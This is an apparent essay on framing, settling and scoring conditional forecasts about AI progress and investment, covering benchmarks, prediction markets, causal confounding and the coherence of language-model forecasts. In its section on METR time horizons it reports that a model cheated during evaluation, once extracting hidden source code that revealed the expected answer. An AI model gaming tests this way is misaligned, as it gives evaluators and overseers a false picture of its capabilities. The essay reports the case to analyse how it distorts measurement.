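The study's numbers imply that the condition had seemed unlikely. The risk from futures in which X holds, P(Y|X) × P(X), cannot exceed the total risk, P(Y). With P(Y) at 0.3% and P(Y|X) at 1.5%, P(X) can be at most 0.3 / 1.5, or 20%. If the risk without X were 0.2%, P(X) would be about 8%. The study's numbers are medians of separate answers, so they may not match any one expert's views, but someone who held all of them would have been surprised by the o3 result.

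The experts' forecast may not be 1.5% now, because they would also have learned that the condition came true years early. That could mean that AI is improving faster than they thought, which would be a reason to go above 1.5%, or that the test is easier than they thought, which would be a reason to stay below it. The researchers could have reduced this problem by testing the best available systems just before the survey and telling participants the scores.

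It is also unclear whether o3 met the condition exactly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a memo on the same study, describes forecasts that assume certain test results in the first quarter of 2026, but o3's result came earlier. One chart in the memo concerns AI outperforming the best of five teams, while the text describes o3 as matching a group of virologists, which is a different threshold. These discrepancies don't make the result less important, but they could cause a dispute over a bet.

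A trial by the company Active Site came closer to measuring the ability that matters by randomly assigning people access to language models and testing how much the models improved their laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk after seeing the results. They also judged that the outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold improvement. AI had therefore passed the written test that the experts associated with higher risk, but the laboratory evidence suggested slightly lower risk. Such a trial is a better proxy than a written test, but it takes much longer, and its results may describe models that newer ones have replaced.

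A panel avoids some of these problems because its members can take all the evidence into account. The rules should fix who sits on it or how the organisers choose members, the exact question, the date of the vote, the majority required and what happens if people drop out. Someone also has to make sure the panel still exists in ten years. It helps to record the share of members who agree as well as the verdict, because a five-to-four vote is much weaker evidence than a nine-to-nothing vote. A practical compromise is to use a number to settle the clear cases and call on the panel only when the number has one of the problems listed in the rules.

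### When the yardstick gives three answers

METR's time horizon can be hard to use as a condition in arguments about AI progress, even though an outside organisation measures it in hours. In June 2026, METR (2026) obtained three very different results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from one set of tests. The model had cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

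METR's standard method, which counts cheating attempts as failures, gave a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). When METR discarded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), but several of the most informative long tasks had no data left. Counting the attempts as successes gave an estimate above 270 hours, well outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

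The condition "if a public model reaches a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of June 2026" failed if cheating counts as failure and held under either alternative treatment of cheating. Specifying "METR's standard method" would settle how to count cheating, but 24 hours lies inside the interval that method gives for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the data are compatible with both answers. METR itself also does not trust the estimate. A stricter rule would count the condition as met only if the whole interval lay above 24 hours and as failed only if it all lay below. The condition would then be unsettled, which fairly describes the evidence, but a forecaster who used this rule would have to accept many void forecasts.

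METR fell back on judgement, using the long-term trend and other benchmark results from OpenAI to conclude that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. A panel could use the same kind of evidence. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR understood this review to cover confidential information and made no changes to its conclusions, but a condition is safer when no interested company can delay or block its source.

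Benchmarks can also change while a forecast is open. Suppose the condition requires a score of at least 50%, and a model solves 47 of 100 problems. The benchmark's developers then remove 10 faulty problems, including 2 that the model had solved. Its score becomes 45 out of 90, or exactly 50%, so the condition is met although the model has not improved. Developers may also retire a benchmark, or models may score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. The following clauses cover these cases.

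| Problem | Clause to agree in advance |
|---|---|
| The score depends on how testers treat cheating | Use the tester's standard method as it stood when the forecast was made. If the tester calls the result unreliable, a panel decides. |
| The developers correct the benchmark | Use the original version if the tester still reports it. Otherwise use the corrected one, and void the forecast if removing faulty problems alone changed the answer. |
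| The developers retire the benchmark | Switch to a named successor with its own threshold. If nobody reports results on either, the forecast is void. |
| Models reach the top of the scale | Set the threshold within the reliable range. A result above that range meets the condition but cannot settle any higher threshold. |
| Nobody tests the newest models | Use the latest result before the deadline if it meets the threshold. Otherwise record the condition as unsettled, not as failed. |

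Each clause for handling a change in the benchmark replaces some of the risk with a different one. A successor benchmark may measure a different skill, and a panel brings back the disagreements that the benchmark score was supposed to avoid. Voiding a forecast whenever its benchmark changes is simple, but it could discard the forecasts for the periods when AI improved fastest.

### A market on the "AI bubble"

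Polymarket's *AI bubble burst by...?* is a real attempt to define a vague event. The market opened on 19 November 2025 and asks whether the AI industry will experience a downturn by the end of 2026. It resolves as Yes if at least three of six events occur:

- Nvidia's closing share price is "down 50% from its all-time high".
- SOXX, a fund that holds semiconductor shares, closes 40% below its record.
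- OpenAI or Anthropic declares bankruptcy.
- Another company acquires OpenAI.
- The price of renting an H100, an older Nvidia AI chip, stays at or below $1.00 on a named index for five days in a row.
- TSMC, ASML, Broadcom, Arista or Super Micro closes 50% below its record.

Most of these thresholds are easy to check, and news reports of a "downturn" cannot trigger a Yes on their own. But one event seems to have already been true on the first day. Mint's *Super Micro Computer shares jump another 9%, recover 18% in three sessions* (2026) gives the server maker's record price as $122.90, in March 2024. Mint's figures imply a price of about $52 at the start of November 2025, about 58% below the record. Panjwani (2026), in *How Is Super Micro Computer's Stock Performance Compared to Other Technology Stocks?*, puts the highest price of the preceding year at $62.36, just over half the record. Unless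 the event had to begin after the market opened, a Yes required only two new events, even if traders thought it required three. Super Micro's shares also fell for reasons specific to the company, dropping by over 30% in October 2024 after its auditor resigned.

The sell-off of November 2026 provides harder cases. Richter reports that Nvidia closed at $125.53 on 20 November, 47% below its October high. The threshold, half that high, was about $118, so Nvidia closed roughly $7 above it. Three other chip makers, SanDisk, Intel and Micron, had fallen 51% to 73%, but none is on the market's list. Five days later, the Philadelphia chip index was down more than 43% from its June record during trading, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). That does not settle the SOXX event either, because the criteria require the fund's closing price, and this is an intraday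 figure for the index.

With Super Micro already counted, falls in Nvidia and SOXX would be enough for a Yes. All three are share-price events, and a broad fall in the stock market could trigger them together without any change in demand for AI. CNA reports that Dell's shares lost 5.7% on the day the chip index fell, even though the server maker had just raised its revenue and profit forecasts for the third time that year. The criteria could also produce a No in a real collapse. If the largest technology companies halved their spending on data centres and OpenAI's private valuation fell by two-thirds, neither would count as one of the six events.

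The causes of the sell-off were mixed as well. NDTV Profit's *Scandal, Bubble Fears, And A Nearly 14% Drop In Nasdaq* (2026) links part of Nvidia's fall to a scandal over its chief executive and an official investigation into its accounts. It also cites Goldman Sachs's view that investors had been marking down AI infrastructure companies since June. A strategist quoted in the Irish Times puts more weight on higher interest rates. The market is easier to settle because no one has to decide between these causes. But a forecast that begins "if the AI bubble bursts" and uses this market as its condition would cover both a management scandal and a failure of demand, and AI companies might respond to the two very differently.

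Other events on the list are ambiguous because each could have more than one cause. A buyer might acquire OpenAI because it is failing or because it is very valuable. The H100 rental price could fall because customers want fewer chips or because they prefer newer ones. The events must also occur "within 90 days of this market's specified timeframe", which might mean that all three must fall within one 90-day period, or that they may happen up to 90 days after the deadline. ClearMarket, a site that rates the clarity of such questions, gives the market a C in *AI bubble burst in 2026?* because the market permits several sources but has no rule for conflicts between them.

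ClearMarket recorded a price equivalent to a 21% chance in early June 2026, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) recorded 6% on 10 October. Traders were betting on three listed events, which is narrower than a headline about the chance that "the AI bubble bursts". It would fix most of the wording problems to measure every fall from a date after the market opened, replace the 90-day phrase with two calendar dates, and rank the sources. Including revenue or investment would bring the criteria closer to the market's title.

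### Rewriting one claim

Nobody could settle the conditional forecast "If scaling continues, the investment will pay off." "Scaling" might mean that companies keep spending more, that they train models with more computing power, or that the models keep improving as a result. "Pay off" might refer to company profits, shareholders' returns or benefits to the whole economy. The forecast also has no date, and it is unclear whose investment it covers.

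A first attempt might be: "If Alphabet and Amazon spend more in 2027 than in 2026, their cloud businesses will earn more in 2029." These companies are convenient because both use calendar years and report the operating income of their cloud businesses separately. But the claim is too easy, since a one-dollar increase would satisfy either half. Companies can also redefine the figures they report. NDTV Profit notes that Nvidia began to classify its sales by the location of customers' headquarters instead of their billing addresses, and that Singapore later disappeared from its breakdown. A forecast about Nvidia's sales to Singapore would have lost its source. With higher thresholds and a clause for such changes, the first version becomes:

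*If Alphabet and Amazon together report at least 25% more spending on property and equipment for 2027 than for 2026, then Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services will together report at least twice as much operating income for 2029 as for 2026.*

The parties use each company's annual report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission as the source, and any accountant could act as judge. If a company redefines its cloud business, the parties use its own recalculated figure for 2026. If it publishes none, the forecast is void. By early 2028, before the outcome year begins, the parties will know whether the condition holds.

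This version no longer measures scaling in the technical sense, because spending can rise just because chips become more expensive. Amazon's total also includes warehouses, and cloud income includes services that have little to do with AI. Doubled income might even be a poor return if the companies had tripled the capital they used to earn it.

Someone who cares more about capability could write a second version:

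*If METR reports by 31 December 2027 that a publicly available model has a 50% time horizon with a 95% confidence interval wholly above 40 hours, then Anthropic will report an operating profit for 2029.*

Forty hours is a working week. It is also the upper end of METR's standard interval for GPT-5.6 Sol, so GPT-5.6 Sol would not meet the condition. METR's standard treatment of cheating applies. METR may need longer tasks to measure a horizon of this length. If it declares that its tests cannot settle the question, a panel of five will decide by 31 March 2028 whether any public model can complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person a week. Each side chooses two members, and those four choose the fifth. The outcome is settled using Anthropic's annual report for 2029. If Anthropic goes bankrupt before then, the outcome counts as a No, because otherwise the worst result would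 void the forecast. A takeover that ends Anthropic's separate reporting does void the forecast.

This forecast uses one company as a proxy for the industry and software work as a proxy for general capability. The model might improve through better algorithms, with little scaling. A profit in 2029 also would not show that Anthropic had recovered its earlier losses.

A third version stays closer to what most people mean by "pay off":

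*If Alphabet and Amazon meet the 25% spending condition, then at least six of nine economists will agree in March 2032 that the data centres and chips these companies bought in 2026 and 2027 have earned, or will earn, more than they cost, including the cost of capital.*

The two sides would appoint the economists, with three reserves, before the end of 2027 and publish the exact question. The economists would vote separately and explain their answers. Five votes in favour would count as a No, but the record would show how close the vote was. This version would involve a long wait and give a less definite answer, because the companies do not publish the profits of individual data centres, so the economists would have to estimate them, and some of the equipment might still be in use.

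The three forecasts could easily have different results. Cloud income might double while Anthropic is still losing money, and a panel might find that the companies had overpaid. Someone who made the original claim can work out what they meant by giving each version a probability. If they are confident about cloud income but not about the panel's verdict, they expect AI to bring in money but are less sure that it will cover the cost. Even careful wording leaves open whether the spending would cause the profits, because strong demand for AI could increase both.

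## Deciding whether the "if" means correlation or cause

"If Alphabet and Amazon spend more, their cloud businesses will earn more" can mean that cloud income tends to be higher in futures where the companies spend more, or that the extra spending would raise cloud income. A conditional probability, P(Y|X), expresses only the first meaning. Researchers write the second as P(Y|do X), the probability of Y if someone brought X about without changing anything that came before it.

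### High capex and strong demand

Suppose demand for AI has a 0.5 chance of being strong next year. AI companies choose high capex with probability 0.8 if demand is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. They meet their revenue targets with probability 0.7 if demand is strong and 0.2 if it is weak, no matter how much they spend.

A causal diagram of this example has arrows from demand to capex and from demand to revenue, but none between capex and revenue. Demand is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things occur together even though neither affects the other. The table shows what happens in 1,000 possible futures.

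| | Strong demand | Weak demand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futures with high capex | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Of these, targets met | 280 | 20 | 300 |
| Futures with low capex | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Of these, targets met | 70 | 80 | 150 |

So P(Y|high capex) is 300/500, or 0.60, and P(Y|low capex) is 150/500, or 0.30. Both forecasts are correct, but the 30-percentage-point gap between them doesn't measure the effect of capex, which is zero by construction.

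P(Y|do high capex) is the probability of Y if a coin toss or a government order set capex high. This removes the arrow from demand to capex, so high capex is no longer a sign of strong demand. Demand is still strong in 500 of the 1,000 futures. Companies meet their targets in 350 of those and in 100 of the other 500, so the probability is 0.45. The same calculation gives 0.45 for low capex.

A confounder can even make a harmful choice look helpful. Suppose high capex lowers the chance of meeting the targets by 10 points at either level of demand, perhaps because managers neglect sales while they build. P(Y|high capex) is then 0.50, still above the 0.30 for low capex. A board that took this as a reason to spend more would reduce its chance of success from 45% to 35%.

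Revenue can also affect capex, since companies that see sales rising early in the year may increase their budgets. Settling the condition before the outcome period starts solves much of this problem, but it doesn't remove the influence of demand, which comes before both capex and revenue.

### What Dynomight and Hanson disagree about

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that organisations use conditional prediction markets to help make decisions. A board could open one market on the company's share price if it dismisses the chief executive and another on the price if it doesn't. The board would compare the two prices before deciding, and traders in the market for the option not taken would get their money back, as in a called-off bet. Hanson uses the name "futarchy" for a system of government in which voters decide what counts as success and the government chooses policies according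 to the prices in such markets.

In 2025, the blogger Dynomight argued that these markets cannot be relied on to reveal causal effects. The argument depends on three premises:

- Because of the refund, traders care only about the futures in which an option is chosen.
- The choice depends on information that the price does not yet include.
- The same information bears on the outcome.

If all three are true, the price of an option includes what people would learn from someone choosing it. In the capex example, a contract on meeting the targets would trade at 60 cents in the high-capex market and 30 cents in the low-capex market.

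Dynomight's best-known illustration uses two coins. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B is a trick coin that lands the same way on every flip, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. For each coin, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if it lands heads. A day before the markets close, the organiser reveals whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails. At the close, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds everyone who bet on the other.

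Coin A is slightly better for anyone who has to choose before that announcement. But a contract on B is worth almost $1. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organiser will flip it and the contract will pay. If B always lands tails, its price will fall and the buyer will get a refund. Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction market Manifold, set up this game, and the price of B quickly rose to about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*.

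In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that such prices are badly biased but denies that this is a general defect of conditional markets. The bias occurs only when new information arrives after traders set the price and before someone decides. In Bailey's game, the closing prices were not misleading, because the traders already knew what kind of coin B was.

In Dynomight's second version of the game, the bias lasts until the markets close. Each day, the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. On a 1 the markets close at once, on a 2 the organiser reveals coin B, and on any other number nothing happens. The markets are equally likely to close before the announcement or after it, so a trader should pay about 74 cents for B. Out of 1,000 games, the organiser flips B in 795, and it lands heads in 590 of those. If a 1 comes up before the announcement, the organiser will flip B because 74 is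 more than 60, although A was the better choice.

That mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but the loss could be larger. If the chance that B always lands heads were 50% instead of 59%, traders should still pay about 67 cents. The prices would then favour a coin that was ten points worse.

Hanson's answer is to hold a new market just before every possible decision date, with three options: flip A, flip B or wait. No information can then arrive between the prices and the decision. A would trade at 60 cents and B at 59. Waiting would be worth about 72 cents because the organiser might learn what kind of coin B is before having to choose, so waiting would correctly have the highest price.

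Hanson and Dynomight therefore agree about what the prices mean in these games, but disagree about how often real decisions follow the harmful sequence and how easily an organisation can avoid it. Manifold's newsletter mostly sides with Hanson, calling the coin game artificial because the odds are known exactly and a decisive announcement is scheduled just before the market closes.

With AI investment, however, news usually arrives between the price and the decision. Suppose someone forecasts today what will happen if Alphabet and Amazon spend 25% more in 2027. The companies will see many months of orders and sales before they decide how much to spend, and those figures also help predict their later income. The forecast can therefore be accurate without measuring the effect of the spending.

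The decision-maker may also know more than the traders from the start. Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* gives an example in which market prices favour keeping a chief executive whom the board should dismiss, given what the traders know. In a simplified version, outsiders think a new product has a 40% chance of succeeding, while the board already knows whether it will. If the product succeeds, the shares will be worth $150 under the current chief executive and $140 under a replacement. If it fails, they will be worth $80 under the current chief executive and $100 under a replacement.

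The board will keep the chief executive if the product succeeds and replace her if it fails. Traders should therefore pay $150 in the "keep" market and $100 in the "replace" market. Yet someone who knew only what the traders know would do better to replace her, because the average value is $116 if she is replaced and $108 if she stays. The board makes the right choice in both cases, but the prices can do damage when someone without its knowledge uses them as advice.

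Hanson designed his example as a worst case. He thinks the problem is rare because most of the other relationships he drew between the two share values do not produce a wrong recommendation. This comparison helps to show which conditions are dangerous, but only data on real decisions could show how common those conditions are.

### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to keep the decision from depending on information that the price doesn't reflect. Hanson suggests letting people with inside information trade, announcing shortly beforehand when the decision will be made, and measuring prices over a short, known period. The decision-maker could also promise to follow the market.

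Anders_H (2015) reached a similar conclusion in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*. Anders_H proposes an absolute commitment to choose according to the closing prices, but notes that this permits only one measure of success, because the prices for two measures might favor different options.

Committing to follow market prices has other drawbacks. A company that must act on Monday's prices cannot respond to Tuesday's news unless it opens a new market. Outsiders may refuse to trade against insiders who know more than they do. In markets on a listed company's shares, insider trading could also be illegal.

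Manifold users tested letting a market make decisions by playing seven rounds of rock paper scissors. Their opponent, a user called Tumbles, committed to a move before each round's market opened. Users then traded on whether Manifold would win the series if it played rock, paper or scissors, and Manifold played the option with the highest price. Manifold won 4–3. The series shows that the procedure can be run, but a player choosing at random would win such a series half the time.

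The same premise also fails if the decision is random, because a choice made by dice reveals nothing about demand or the board's private knowledge. Hanson's version starts with a roll of two dice. If both show a one, a coin toss decides whether to change the policy, and traders look at the prices of contracts that apply only in this case. Otherwise the decision-maker chooses in the usual way and the contracts are void.

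Choosing a policy at random will sometimes mean choosing a bad one. Hanson therefore suggests a less risky rule, which randomly rejects about 5% of the changes an organisation would otherwise accept. An AI company following this rule would randomly cancel about one in twenty of its approved data centres.

The contracts then need to specify which cancellations they cover. Suppose a company considers 1,000 projects, rejects 500 on their merits and randomly cancels 25 of the other 500. A contract covering every project that does not go ahead would mostly reflect the 500 ordinary rejections. The contract should instead cover only the 25 random cancellations, as a reader of Hanson's post suggested. Hanson notes that even with this rule, the estimates for projects that do go ahead may still be biased.

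Traders also need a reason to take part. In the dice scheme, a contract on one particular policy has a 1 in 72 chance of surviving. Suppose a trader can buy a contract for 50 cents that she thinks is worth 55 cents if it survives. Her expected profit is about 0.07 cents. If the market holds her money for a year without paying interest, she gives up the 2 cents it would have earned in a savings account at 4%. She has no financial reason to correct the price, so prices may be inaccurate even if the design is sound in theory.

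Conditioning on more variables addresses the premise that the missing information is relevant to the outcome. Once forecasters condition on everything that affects both the choice and the outcome, the choice gives them no further information about those factors. Anders_H illustrates this with an invented 2016 US election between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush. Clinton wins in three of seven equally likely futures and Bush wins in the other four. North Korea attacks a US city in one of the futures where Clinton wins and one where Bush wins. The chance of an attack is therefore one in three if Clinton wins and one in four if Bush wins.

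In this example, the winner has no effect on the risk of an attack, which would be two in seven if someone installed either candidate. The confounder is whether Kim Jong Un stays in power, which affects both the election and the risk of an attack. If he stays, the risk is one in two whoever wins, and if he falls, it is zero.

Forecasters can combine the separate answers with the adjustment formula:

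P(Y|do X) = P(Y|X, Z) × P(Z) + P(Y|X, not-Z) × P(not-Z)

Here Z is the confounder, which in the capex example is strong demand, so the formula gives 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.45. The ordinary conditional probability gave the misleading 0.60 because it weights the two levels of demand by how likely they are among futures with high capex, while the formula weights them by how likely they are overall.

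This remedy requires no random decisions, but the number of markets grows quickly. With two options, one yes-or-no confounder requires four conditional markets, and ten could require 2,048, nearly all of which would end in refunds. A reader replied to the 2015 post that forecasters may need far fewer markets when the causal diagram has few arrows, but they would still have to agree on the diagram. Anders_H points out that experts may disagree about the confounders or change their minds while the market is open.

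Adding variables can also distort the estimated effect. If capex raises revenue by giving companies more computing capacity, comparing only futures with equal capacity would hide that effect. Forecasters should include causes of the spending, such as demand, and leave out its consequences.

### When the forecast steers the decision

A different problem arises when people pay forecasters for accuracy and then use the forecasts to choose an action. Chen, Kash and colleagues explain in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that only predictions about the chosen action can be checked, because the other actions are never taken. This can give an expert a reason to mislead even if there is no confounding and she knows the causal effects perfectly.

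Suppose a company will build whichever of two projects is forecast as more likely to succeed. The current forecasts are 80% for project A and 20% for project B. An expert knows that A's forecast is right but that B's true chance is 50%. The company pays her $100 times the amount by which she reduces the forecast's squared error, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. She reports last, so nobody can correct her.

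If she is honest, she raises the forecast for B to 50%. The company still builds A, so it never checks her correction and pays her nothing. If she also lowers the forecast for A to 40%, the company builds B. She then earns an expected $9 for her accurate forecast for B and loses nothing for her false one for A, because A is never built. The company ends up with a project that has a 50% chance of success instead of one that has an 80% chance.

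Othman and Sandholm proved that in some decision markets, a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision may profit by bringing about a worse choice (as summarised in *Carroll Mechanisms*, 2026). Manipulation may cost traders who do have a stake even less. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* notes that trades in a void market have no financial consequences, so someone can bet against a rival option to lower its price and get a refund when the company rejects it.

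An honest mistake can also persist in a void market. Suppose the "don't build" contract trades too low because traders think only a company in trouble would cancel a data centre. A trader who sees the mistake earns nothing by buying a little, since the company will still build and her trade will be refunded. She can profit only if she has enough money to change the decision. Basing the decision on market prices therefore doesn't guarantee that the losing option is priced correctly.

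The standard solution is to give every option some chance of being chosen and to raise the payments for forecasts about unlikely choices. Under the rule described in *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021), the organiser multiplies the payment for forecasts about an option by 1/φ, where φ is the option's probability of being chosen. In the expected payment, φ and 1/φ cancel, so it is the same as if the organiser could check every option.

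Suppose the company builds the higher-rated project with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. If the expert is honest, there is now a 10% chance that her correction to B will be checked, and her payment is multiplied by ten if it is, so she expects $9. If she lies about A, she still expects $9 for B but loses an expected $16 for A, so she does better by being honest.

To keep the expert honest, the company builds the worse project 10% of the time, which lowers its overall chance of success from 80% to 77%. The payments also become erratic. When the company builds B, the honest expert receives $390 if the project succeeds and owes $210 if it fails. Reducing the chance of building the worse project to 1% would make both amounts ten times larger. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, therefore look for ways to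 avoid random choices.

One proposal is to have experts forecast something the decision-maker will observe whichever option she chooses. For example, a company might already hold the confidential results of a customer survey and ask experts to predict them. It could score every forecast against the survey and then build the project that looks best. In simulations, agents trained with one such mechanism performed about as well as a statistical model that had all their information. For this to work, the survey must be a good guide to success, and the experts must trust the company to report it honestly.

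A company could instead ask one expert what to do, an approach that Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) study in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*. If she receives a share of the profit, she has a reason to recommend the better project. The company gets a recommendation but no tested estimate for each option. This approach also makes it harder to pay several advisers who contradict one another.

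None of this affects a forecaster whose answers don't influence the choice. A member of the public who predicts Amazon's cloud income under high and low capex gains nothing by distorting one of the forecasts, because Amazon won't use them to set its budget. A respected panel advising a government may have a reason to distort its forecasts, since they could influence what the government chooses.

### When a correlation is enough

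An ordinary conditional forecast is enough for someone who will respond to the condition without trying to change it. In the example above, a bank that lends to cloud companies should raise its probability that they will meet their targets from 45% to 60% when it sees high capex, even though demand explains the whole increase. Similarly, government planners can treat the completion of month-long research projects by AI systems as an early warning and prepare for faster AI progress, whether the projects cause that progress or are only a sign of it.

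A forecast based on correlation holds only if the condition comes about in the usual way. If a new subsidy pays for the data centres, high capex is a much weaker sign of demand, and the bank should move its forecast back towards 45%. Anyone using such a forecast for planning should therefore first ask why the condition occurred.

A board choosing a budget needs the causal reading. If it sees a 60% chance of success with high capex and 30% with low capex, it may think spending more would double its chance, but its chance is 45% either way. A paper surveying 69 leading economists likewise cautions that the gaps between its AI scenarios are not clean causal effects.

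Policies meant to prevent disasters are especially easy to misjudge. Suppose AI is highly dangerous in 20% of possible futures, and a pause in development would halve the risk of catastrophe in every future. Without a pause, the risk is 20% in the dangerous futures and 1% in the safer ones. Governments pause in 80% of the dangerous futures and 5% of the safer ones. Catastrophe then happens in about 8% of the futures with a pause and about 2% of those without one. A reader might conclude that pausing quadruples the risk, when pausing halves it.

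A forecast intended to guide a choice should therefore name who would cause the condition, when, and what would stay the same. "If Congress requires a six-month pause in January, with the evidence about AI's dangers unchanged" is a different condition from "if there is a pause". Forecasters can give probabilities for both, and if these differ, they should explain what they would infer from an ordinary pause that they would not infer from the imposed one. Nobody can check the causal forecast directly without something close to an experiment, so a good record on ordinary conditional forecasts is only indirect evidence that a forecaster's causal estimates are sound.

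## Eliciting, checking and scoring the numbers

Once a forecaster knows what the "if" means, she should estimate four probabilities in this order: X, Y if X happens, Y if X does not happen, and Y overall. Starting with X makes her think about how it might come about before she judges its consequences. The first three numbers determine the fourth by the law of total probability, so asking for it separately checks whether her answers are consistent. The check only works if she estimates the fourth by judgement instead of calculating it from the other three. To discourage calculation, an interviewer can hide the last question among unrelated ones or ask it on another day, and someone questioning a language model can ask it in a new session.

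### Repairing answers that do not fit together

Mara, another invented forecaster, is considering the claim about Alphabet and Amazon. X is that they raise their spending by at least 25% in 2027, and Y is that their cloud businesses earn at least twice as much in 2029 as in 2026. She gives X a probability of 40%. She puts Y at 50% if X happens and 20% if it doesn't. A week later, she says that Y has a 45% chance overall. Her earlier answers imply a lower figure:

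0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.32

If Mara rounds every answer to the nearest 5%, rounding alone could produce a gap of almost 6 points. Her gap is 13 points, so at least one answer doesn't reflect what she thinks. Changing any one of the four answers would make them coherent, meaning that a single set of beliefs could produce all four.

| Answer that Mara could change | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Overall chance that cloud income doubles | 45% | 32% |
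| Chance that the companies raise spending by 25% | 40% | 83% |
| Chance that income doubles if they do | 50% | 82.5% |
| Chance that income doubles if they don't | 20% | 42% |

She should change the answer she has the weakest reasons for. The 83% is a clue that she may have been picturing the higher spending when she gave her overall forecast. If so, 45% was close to a conditional forecast, and 32% is the better overall figure. She might instead decide that several answers were a little off. For example, raising P(X) to 50% and P(Y|not-X) to 25% would give 37.5% overall.

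Some sets of forecasts can't be made consistent by changing P(X) alone. The overall forecast is a weighted average of the two conditional forecasts, so it has to lie between them, which anyone can check without a calculator. If Mara had said 55% overall, no value of P(X) could have reconciled that with her conditional forecasts of 50% and 20%.

Longer chains of events need a similar test. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) multiplies the probability of one event by that of a second given the first, and then by that of a third given both. The product should equal the forecast probability that all three will happen. The test allows for small random errors in each answer, so it flags only gaps that such errors would rarely produce. Economists' answers can be checked in much the same way when a survey such as *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asks about growth both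 overall and under a scenario.

### What an inconsistency would cost

A conditional probability is the fair price of a bet that pays $1 if the outcome happens and is refunded if the condition isn't met. Mara should therefore be willing to buy or sell such a bet on cloud income doubling for 50 cents.

Her four answers would let an opponent take money from her whatever happens. He sells her an ordinary ticket on Y for 45 cents. He also buys two called-off tickets on Y from her, paying 50 cents for the one that stands if X happens and 20 cents for the one that stands if X fails. Only one of these two will stand, and its payout will match what he owes her on the ordinary ticket. On these three tickets, he loses 5 cents if X happens and gains 25 cents if X fails.

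To even this out, he buys a ticket from her that pays 30 cents if X happens. At her 40% probability, the fair price is 12 cents. He now makes 13 cents whether or not X happens, which is the gap between her stated forecast and the one her other answers imply.

Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. De Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it. But coherent forecasts can still be inaccurate, as Andrews and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. For example, a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% is coherent.

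### How coherent AI forecasters are

People increasingly ask language models for forecasts, and a model can answer thousands of conditional questions long before anyone knows whether the conditions will be met. The coherence of its answers is one of the few things researchers can test straight away.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, put a version of Mara's four questions to seven recent models. In one of his invented cases, several sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the model sees how often some of them have been right before. Separate sessions ask how likely the plant is to close, how likely it is that one newspaper is careful, and how likely the plant is to close if the newspaper is careful or careless. The correct answers fit together:

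0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came close to this standard. Their direct answers differed from the ones implied by their other answers by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the least coherent, with an average gap equivalent to about 9 points for an event near an even chance. The models did well on simple calculations but worse when the evidence was in words such as "usually" and the claim required several things to be true at once. Haiku's average gap on those harder questions was equivalent to about 19 points near an even chance. Most forecasts about AI and the economy are more like the harder questions than like simple calculations.

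Some gaps came from unstable answers. When Potash reworded the questions, GLM 5.3's inconsistencies mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers should reduce them. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but more of its inconsistency remained under every wording. Longer reasoning did not make answers to the same question more coherent.

In Potash's results, the calculated forecast was closer to the truth than the direct one in only 39–49% of cases, depending on the model, so always trusting the calculated forecast is probably not a good way to repair an inconsistent set. A large gap between the two was still a useful warning, because direct forecasts with large gaps had two to five times the error of those with small gaps. Part of that relationship is automatic, since two numbers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

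DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM 5.3 also treated a correlation as a causal effect on one question about charging batteries. Both had every number needed to calculate the effect of imposing a charging method, but they gave the success rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge that way. DeepSeek answered 67% instead of 60.5%.

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on real stock returns. They asked for the probability that a share's next daily return would fall in various ranges, one question per session, and calculated the largest profit that a Dutch book could guarantee. This profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked against GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. In one set of answers, a small fall had a probability of 40% and a small rise 38%, but the probability of one or the other was 82%. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, although accuracy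 varied much less than coherence.

Answers were less coherent when questions linked two days or two companies, which is a bad sign for conditional forecasting because it depends on such links. GPT-OSS-120B also became much less coherent when the person asking added an irrelevant remark that their gut feeling was around 70%. But when Andrews and Sarkar asked it all 14 questions about one day's return together, its inconsistency almost disappeared. So it makes sense to ask the questions separately to find inconsistencies, then show the forecaster all the answers together before accepting final numbers.

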